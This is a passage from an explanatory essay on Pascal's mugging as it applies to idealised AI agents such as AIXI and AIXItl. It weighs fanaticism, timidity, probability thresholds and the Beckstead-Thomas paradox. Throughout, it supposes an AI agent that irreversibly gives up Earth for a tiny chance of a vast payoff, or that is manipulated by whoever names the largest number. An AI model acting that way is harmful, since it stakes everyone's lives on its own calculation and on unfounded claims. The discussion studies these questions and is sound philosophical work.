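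The main practical advantage of speed priors is that a computer can calculate them to any desired accuracy, although Filan and colleagues show that this may take exponential time for Schmidhuber's prior and even longer for theirs. The expected number of lives is harder to calculate. Suppose a program runs some other calculation and, if it finishes after s steps, creates s lives at one step each. The program adds a fixed fraction of 2^(−ℓ) to the expected number of lives if the calculation finishes and nothing if it doesn't. Anyone who could calculate the expected number to any desired accuracy could therefore determine whether any given calculation finishes, which no general method can do.

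### Agents that cannot run long programs

Schmidhuber's AIS, a version of AIXI that uses the speed prior, assigns low probability to long computations. Another agent might ignore them only because its computer can't finish them. If both agents received faster computers, AIS would approximate the same probabilities more accurately, while the other agent would add hypotheses it had previously left out. It might then change its decision about giving up Earth without having learned anything new about the world.

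Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes an agent that weights hypotheses by length, as AIXI does, but includes only those that have at most l bits and take at most t steps. There are fewer than 2^(l+1) such hypotheses, so if each has a finite payoff, the expected utility is a finite sum and can't diverge in the way de Blanc described.

But the largest terms in the sum may depend on where the agent cuts it off. Suppose first that only program length has a limit. If Hänni's programs can use 20 bits to specify m, the largest payoff is about 1,000↑↑↑1,000 lives. With 22 bits it is about 2,000↑↑↑2,000, which outweighs all the earlier payoffs combined. If the longest programs reward keeping Earth at one limit and giving it up at the next, the agent's choice reverses each time the limit rises.

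A time limit gives more protection if the programs have to compute lives one by one. With a limit of 10^30 steps, no hypothesis can include more than 10^30 lives, so it can outweigh Earth only if it adds fewer than about 67 bits to the program. A faster computer would raise that figure. The limit doesn't stop programs that write down a huge payoff instead of computing it, since 10^30 steps are enough to write a number with about 10^30 digits.

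Hutter's better-known limited agent, AIXItl, restricts the programs that choose its actions but leaves its hypotheses about the world unrestricted. It considers programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per decision. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of future reward. AIXItl keeps a program only if it finds a proof, up to a fixed length, that the program never overestimates its expected reward under the full universal prior. It then takes the action with the highest estimate.

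The test works because AIXI's expected rewards are finite. If rewards can't be negative but have no upper limit, every program's expected reward can be infinite, in which case no finite estimate is too high. If AIXItl can prove this, every program within its limits could pass the test, and the one that outputs the largest number would determine the action, even if that number has nothing to do with the action's consequences. Giving the programs a few more bits or steps could let a different one output a larger number, and its action might be to give up Earth.

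### Whether the agent would be too slow to act

One response to the whole problem is that an agent like this would be too slow to do anything. AIXItl needs about 2^l × t steps for each decision. If l is only 1,000, that is more than 10^301 steps, even if each program takes a single step. *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) points out that simulating even one person's surroundings would require far too large an l, and that a more powerful variant by Susumu Katayama has the same problem. Hutter calls the agent that limits its hypotheses practically useless. In chess, it is guaranteed only to do better than programs that search every line of play, which play very badly in any reasonable amount of time.

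The slowness of these agents is a good reason not to expect anyone to build them, but it doesn't show that their choices would be right. It would stop them from giving up Earth, but it would also stop them from doing useful things, such as saving Earth from an asteroid.

The objection also doesn't apply to every agent that reasons similarly. AIXItl is slow because it runs every program within its limits, but an agent doesn't need that search if a stranger has told it the story. The kind of bounded AI that worried Yudkowsky could estimate that the story needs a million bits and multiply 2^(−1,000,000) by 10^(10^6) almost instantly, without simulating anyone.

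## Whether giving up Earth would be a mistake

The proposals for changing the agent's prior or its utility scale all assume that it would be wrong to give up Earth for a tiny chance of a vast payoff. In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky questioned that judgement. A mind that worked strictly by Solomonoff induction would accept whatever answer it calculated, without looking for reasons why the mugging matters less than Earth. Yudkowsky was looking for such reasons, so he had to be comparing the agent's answer with some other standard. He asked what that standard was, and whether he, rather than the agent, might be wrong.

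He suggested that he might have an instinct to resist arguments that anyone could make, might ignore very small probabilities, or might dislike any plan that leads to a loss if the most probable account of the world is true. He thought he might have an answer if he could state the right standard precisely.

A plan isn't a mistake just because it will probably turn out badly. In *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) describes Kayla, who has a minor cough and stays away from her mother's birthday party in case she has COVID-19 and infects her grandfather. She is almost sure that the cough is an allergy and that she is disappointing her mother for nothing, but staying away is still reasonable. An agent that rejected every plan that would probably turn out badly would go to the party. It would also refuse to spend anything on deflecting an asteroid with a 5 per cent chance of hitting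 Earth.

People's reactions to long odds may not be reliable either. Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, cites a study in which jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as with a rate of 1 in 1,000,000. In another study, subjects wouldn't pay anything to insure against a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophic loss. If people misjudge a 1 per cent chance, their reaction to a probability of 2^(−1,000,000) deserves little trust. This weakens the judgement that giving up Earth is wrong, but it doesn't show that giving up Earth is right. Wilkinson argues for that separately, without assuming expected utility theory.

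### Trading Earth away in small steps

Wilkinson defends fanaticism, which he defines as the view that for any finite value and any probability above zero, however tiny, there is some larger finite value so great that having that probability of getting it is better than getting the smaller value for certain. On this view, if lives are what matters, then however small the chance of a payoff, some number of lives would be large enough to justify giving up Earth for it.

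*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) contains one argument for this. God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten happy years with probability 0.999. The person accepts, and the devil then offers a hundred years with probability 0.999². After 50,000 such trades, the person holds a ticket for 10^50,000 happy years that has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and dies that night.

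The devil could make the same offers to an agent that controls Earth's fate. Each trade would multiply the number of lives by ten and the chance of saving them by 0.999, and nobody would survive if the ticket failed.

| Trades accepted | Lives if the ticket works | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 × 10^9 | certain |
| 1 | 8 × 10^10 | 99.9 per cent |
| 100 | 8 × 10^109 | 90.5 per cent |
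| 693 | 8 × 10^702 | 50 per cent |
| 10,000 | 8 × 10^10,009 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 8 × 10^50,009 | 1 in 5 × 10^21 |

After about 692,800 trades, the chance has fallen to 2^(−1,000,000), the probability of the stranger's million-bit story. The ticket is then for about 10^692,810 lives, far fewer than the 10^(10^6) in that story. So someone who thinks that every trade is an improvement, and that a series of improvements is itself an improvement, must also prefer the stranger's gamble to keeping Earth.

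Beckstead and Thomas prove that this problem is general. A theory that ranks uncertain prospects must have at least one of three properties:

- **Recklessness**, which is nearly the same as Wilkinson's fanaticism. The theory prefers an arbitrarily small chance of some vast payoff to any sure thing.
- **Timidity.** At some point, no increase in the payoff can make up for a slight drop in its probability.
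- **Non-transitivity.** The theory ranks A above B and B above C, but not A above C.

The proof follows the devil's trades. If a theory isn't timid, some larger payoff always makes up for the next small drop in probability. A finite number of these drops can reduce certainty to any probability above zero, so by transitivity the last ticket is better than the first.

An agent that keeps Earth must therefore refuse some trade or have non-transitive preferences. If its preferences are non-transitive, it might take all 50,000 trades, pay a fee to get Earth back, and then start again. Bounded utility is a form of timidity. If the agent's utility from saving n lives is n/(n + 10^20), it accepts fourteen trades, which give it a 98.6 per cent chance of saving 8 × 10^23 lives, and refuses the fifteenth.

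Wilkinson admits that having to refuse one of the trades may seem a minor drawback if it avoids fanaticism. Beckstead and Thomas try to show that the drawback is more serious than it looks. Suppose a raffle ticket has a 10 per cent chance of winning, and a win saves 1,000 lives. Someone then changes the prize a thousand times. Each change makes a win save ten times as many people as before, except in the same 1 per cent of wins, where it saves one person fewer. The final ticket has a 9.9 per cent chance of saving 10^1,003 people, and a 0.1 per cent chance of winning but saving nobody. Each change looks like an obvious improvement, because at worst it saves one fewer person, with a probability of one in a thousand. But for some raffle of this kind, a timid theory implies that the final ticket is not better than the original.

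### Scale and ancient Egypt

Wilkinson's other arguments are about what people must accept if they reject fanaticism. He assumes that the value of a world is the total value of the lives in it, so an extra life always adds the same amount.

Suppose an agent wouldn't give up Earth for a one in a trillion chance of any payoff, but would give up a single life for the same chance of a large enough payoff. Multiplying both the loss and the payoff in the second choice by 8 billion turns it into a choice about Earth, and the agent's preference reverses even though only the scale has changed. The agent could avoid this by refusing to give up even the most trivial benefit at those odds. But then there must be two almost identical probabilities such that no payoff at the lower one is better than a trivial benefit at the higher one. Wilkinson finds both results absurd. The reversal won't trouble people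 who think the end of humanity is worse than 8 billion separate deaths, but they have already rejected his assumption about value.

Wilkinson's Egyptology argument adapts an older objection to some theories of population ethics, that a decision today shouldn't depend on how well people lived in ancient Egypt. The choices of an agent with bounded utility do depend on this, because lives elsewhere affect how much Earth adds to its utility. Another agent might rank its options the same way however much value it knew the past contained. Wilkinson shows that if this agent rejects fanaticism, its uncertainty about the past can still change its choice. Tarsney found that if that uncertainty is spread widely and smoothly enough, the gamble stochastically dominates keeping Earth. The agent would then have to prefer the gamble, even though it wouldn't if it knew how much value the past contained, whatever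 the amount.

A Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very thick tails, would be enough for a one in a trillion chance of a sufficiently vast payoff. Half of its probability would have to lie more than about 8 × 10^21 lives from the centre. Nobody is that unsure about ancient Egypt, and Wilkinson concedes that people may know enough about it to avoid the problem. Uncertainty about distant galaxies could be far greater.

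He thinks his Indology argument is even stronger. Suppose the uncertainty is about the Indus Valley Civilisation, a Bronze Age society that archaeologists know less about, and that a few years of excavation could resolve it. The agent knows that, whatever it discovers, it will then judge the gamble no better than keeping Earth. But before the excavation it must judge the gamble better, so it would give up Earth now, knowing that after the excavation it would have no reason to.

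### Russell's reply

Russell argues that the general principles behind such arguments conflict with fanaticism itself. One of them is separability, which says that adding the same events in a distant galaxy to two prospects doesn't change which is better. Beckstead and Thomas use separability to argue against timidity.

Russell tests it with three lotteries. Lottery W is the St Petersburg gamble with lives as prizes. It creates 2 lives with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, and so on. Lotteries X and Y have the same probabilities, but every prize is one life smaller: 1, 3, 7, and so on. W stochastically dominates both, so it is better than either. By separability, two copies of W, one here and one in a distant galaxy, must be better than X here and Y there.

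But a single coin toss can link the outcomes of X and Y. If it lands heads, X creates 1 life and Y creates one life fewer than two copies of W. If it lands tails, X and Y swap outcomes. Each lottery has the same probabilities as before, but together they always create as many lives as the two copies of W. If W creates 4 lives, for example, X and Y create 1 + 7 = 8. Separability therefore ranks one prospect above another that always has the same total. Anyone who cares only about the number of lives has to give up either separability or stochastic dominance, and Russell gives up separability.

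The Indology argument relies on the principle that people should already accept a judgement they know they would reach after learning more. He argues that this principle is also inconsistent with fanaticism. He doesn't conclude that fanaticism is false. Restricted versions of both principles, with stronger supporting assumptions, still lead to fanaticism, and he finds every consistent view very strange. Wilkinson (2023), in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, replied that the premises of the Egyptology argument survive the objections.

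Russell's reply uses lotteries with infinitely many possible prizes, so a separability principle that covered only gambles with finitely many outcomes would avoid the contradiction. But that principle would never apply to a Solomonoff agent, because under the universal prior every action has infinitely many possible outcomes.

### What else a fanatical agent would do

An agent can give up premise 4 and still be fanatical, because fanaticism doesn't require it to maximise expected utility. Beckstead and Thomas show that such an agent still has the trouble with infinite gambles. Since the agent is fanatical, there is some payoff x₁ such that a 1/2 chance of x₁ is better than keeping Earth as it is now. There is also a payoff x₂ such that a 1/4 chance of x₂ is better than a certain x₁, a payoff x₃ such that a 1/8 chance of x₃ is better than a certain x₂, and so on. Their argument uses a gamble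 that gives x₁ with probability 1/2, x₂ with probability 1/4, x₃ with probability 1/8, and so on for ever.

This gamble is better than every prize it can give. It is better than x₂, for instance, because its 1/8 chance of x₃ is already better than x₂. So if the agent won a galaxy full of happy people, it would give them all up to play again, and it would do the same after the next win.

Fanaticism also leads to what Beckstead and Thomas call infinity obsession. Since the agent prefers a tiny chance of a large finite payoff to Earth, it must prefer the same chance of an infinite payoff to Earth as well. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a civilisation that has reached the limits of technology and is almost certain that no infinite payoff is possible. If it were fanatical, it would probably spend nearly everything on research into infinite payoffs instead of on a utopia, and continue however often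 the research failed. A Solomonoff agent would never have a reason to stop, because a program that creates happy lives for ever can be short, so it always has some weight.

Someone who is unsure whether to be fanatical may still have to act fanatically. Suppose a person gives a timid theory a 99 per cent chance of being right and a fanatical theory 1 per cent, and both theories rank options by expected utility. If the person also maximises expected utility, and ranks options as the theories do whenever both give the same ranking, a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi implies that the person's utility is a weighted sum of the two theories' utilities. The fanatical theory's utility has no upper limit, so the sum doesn't either, and the person has to be fanatical. Beckstead and Thomas mention that the person could avoid this by following whichever theory seems most probable.

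*Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024) responds to their paper by denying that anyone needs to solve the paradox. It argues that people can put formal decision theory aside without being irrational when it gives bad results, as they have done for almost all of history. This may be good advice for a person, but Yudkowsky's agent can't follow it, because it has no judgement apart from its code. Its designer would have to write a rule for when to abandon the calculation and what to do instead. If the complete set of rules ranked the agent's options, that ranking would still have to be reckless, timid or non-transitive.

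### Ignoring very small probabilities

Many people would refuse the stranger because his chance of being honest is too small to consider. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed in 1714 that people treat very small probabilities as zero, and the philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have recently defended versions of this idea.

A fixed threshold would rule out the million-bit story unless the threshold were below 10^(−301,030). It would also make expected utility finite if the agent applied it to each program separately. With a threshold of one in a billion, for example, the agent would consider at most a billion programs, because no more than that can each have a probability of one in a billion or higher.

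According to Wilkinson, Smith argues that decision-making is a practical activity. People can't calculate probabilities with unlimited precision, so any rule for making decisions must allow a margin of error. A rule that lets people ignore outcomes with a probability of zero must also let them ignore outcomes with a probability close enough to zero.

Wilkinson answers that the same reasoning applies to the new rule. If people may ignore probabilities below one in a million, they need a margin of error around that threshold too, so they may ignore those below two in a million, then three in a million, and eventually all probabilities. Smith seems to prefer a threshold that varies with the choice and, in gambles with finitely many outcomes, is lower than the probability of the least likely outcome. That version is compatible with fanaticism. The argument from limited precision also doesn't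 apply to an ideal Solomonoff agent, which knows its probabilities exactly, though it might apply to a machine that only approximates them.

The usual defence of expected value requires that people can repeat a very long shot until it succeeds, and Monton argues that they can't, because they live only once. Wilkinson accepts that this may matter when people are deciding about their own lives, but thinks it matters less for moral decisions, because countless people make them and even very long shots will pay off for someone. This is a weak reason to gamble with Earth, because there is only one Earth, and at the odds of the million-bit story, about 10^301,030 agents would have to sacrifice their planets before one success could be expected. Wilkinson thinks the universe plausibly contains infinitely many decision-makers, but someone who doubts this can't rely on the gamble paying off for one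 of them.

Ignoring small risks can also destroy Earth. Suppose the agent ignores any probability below one in a million, and it can earn a dollar by doing something that has a one in two million chance of destroying Earth. It takes the dollar. If it does this ten million times, Earth has less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving. The agent could avoid this by treating the whole series as a single choice, but then its decision depends on how it groups its choices.

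### How grouping programs can change the choice

An agent that ignores outcomes below some probability threshold also has to decide what counts as a single outcome. Beckstead and Thomas give the example of an even chance of ten happy years. If "ten happy years" is one outcome, its probability is well above any reasonable threshold. But those years could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below the threshold. If the agent treated each way as a separate outcome, it would ignore them all and see no value in the offer.

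Solomonoff induction makes this problem hard to avoid. Suppose the ordinary account of the world leaves the results of 100 future coin flips open. A program that prints the complete future must specify those results, so the ordinary account divides into 2^100 programs, each with a probability of at most about 8 × 10^(−31). An agent that ignored every program with a probability below one in a million would ignore the whole ordinary world. In the recipe for the universal prior that lists probabilistic hypotheses, however, the ordinary laws of physics could count as one hypothesis with a high probability. So the two recipes, though equivalent for prediction, may lead to different choices once the agent uses a threshold.

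How outcomes are grouped can also determine whether the agent keeps Earth. Suppose there are 1,000 stories in which giving up Earth creates 10^30 lives elsewhere. They differ only in the year those lives begin, and each has a probability of one in 100 million. (The real probabilities would be far smaller, but these keep the arithmetic simple.) Together, the stories have a probability of one in 100,000. The remaining 99.999 per cent belongs to ordinary futures, in which giving up Earth loses 8 billion lives and creates none. The table shows what happens if the agent ignores every outcome with a probability below one in a million.

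| What counts as one outcome | Ordinary futures | Stories with the payoff | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A complete history of the world | ignored | ignored | no preference |
| The year in which the new lives begin, if they do | counted | ignored | keep Earth |
| The number of lives gained or lost | counted | counted | give up Earth |

In the last row, the expected gain is 10^25 lives, which easily outweighs Earth. The programs, their probabilities and the number of lives are the same in every row. The universal prior doesn't determine which grouping is correct.

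Beckstead and Thomas suggest a version that doesn't depend on such descriptions, which they call tail discounting. The agent ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best and sets aside a small part of the probability at each end, using it only to break ties. This groups outcomes by value, as in the last row of the table. If the agent sets aside a probability of one in a million at each end, it still counts nine tenths of the payoff's probability and gives up Earth. If it sets aside one in 10,000, it keeps Earth.

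Earth's safety then depends on the combined probability of all the programs with vast payoffs, rather than on the length of any one program. Each long program has a tiny weight, but there are a great many of them, and no computer can determine their total weight exactly. To protect Earth, a designer would have to set the probability threshold above this unknown total. A higher threshold would also make the agent ignore more of the ordinary dangers to Earth.

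The threshold also leads to strange choices just above and below it. Beckstead and Thomas point out that an agent with a threshold of 0.00001 would still give up any finite good for a 0.000011 chance of a large enough payoff. Just below the threshold, it wouldn't prefer a chance of creating 10^80 lives to a very slightly higher chance of creating one. They say the threshold might be vague, but they doubt that any threshold would rule out all the objectionable gambles and no others.

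### Whether yielding invites exploitation

In the 2007 discussion, one commenter justified refusing the stranger without relying on a particular threshold. He argued that if people let extremely unlikely threats control their decisions, anyone could manipulate them by making unfounded claims with large enough numbers. Once others learned this, these people would have no acceptable outcomes left. This matches Yudkowsky's suggestion that he had an instinct to resist arguments that anyone could make.

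Suppose the agent becomes slightly more confident that a payoff is real when someone claims it is. A liar could then tell the agent that 3↑↑↑↑3 people will die unless it gives up Earth. People on Earth could answer that 3↑↑↑↑↑3 people will die if it gives up Earth, and the liar could add another arrow. The agent would side with whoever named the largest number, so nobody would want to leave Earth in its care.

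Mowshowitz's policy of refusing demands backed only by words would remove a liar's reason to make the threat, which may explain much of people's confidence that giving in is wrong. But for an agent that gives full weight to vast payoffs, those payoffs may still outweigh everything the policy protects.

The policy also works only on beings that can respond to it. A liar may stop trying after hearing that the agent always refuses. But even without a mugger, the lengths of some programs could lead the agent to sacrifice Earth, and a reputation for refusing can't change those lengths.
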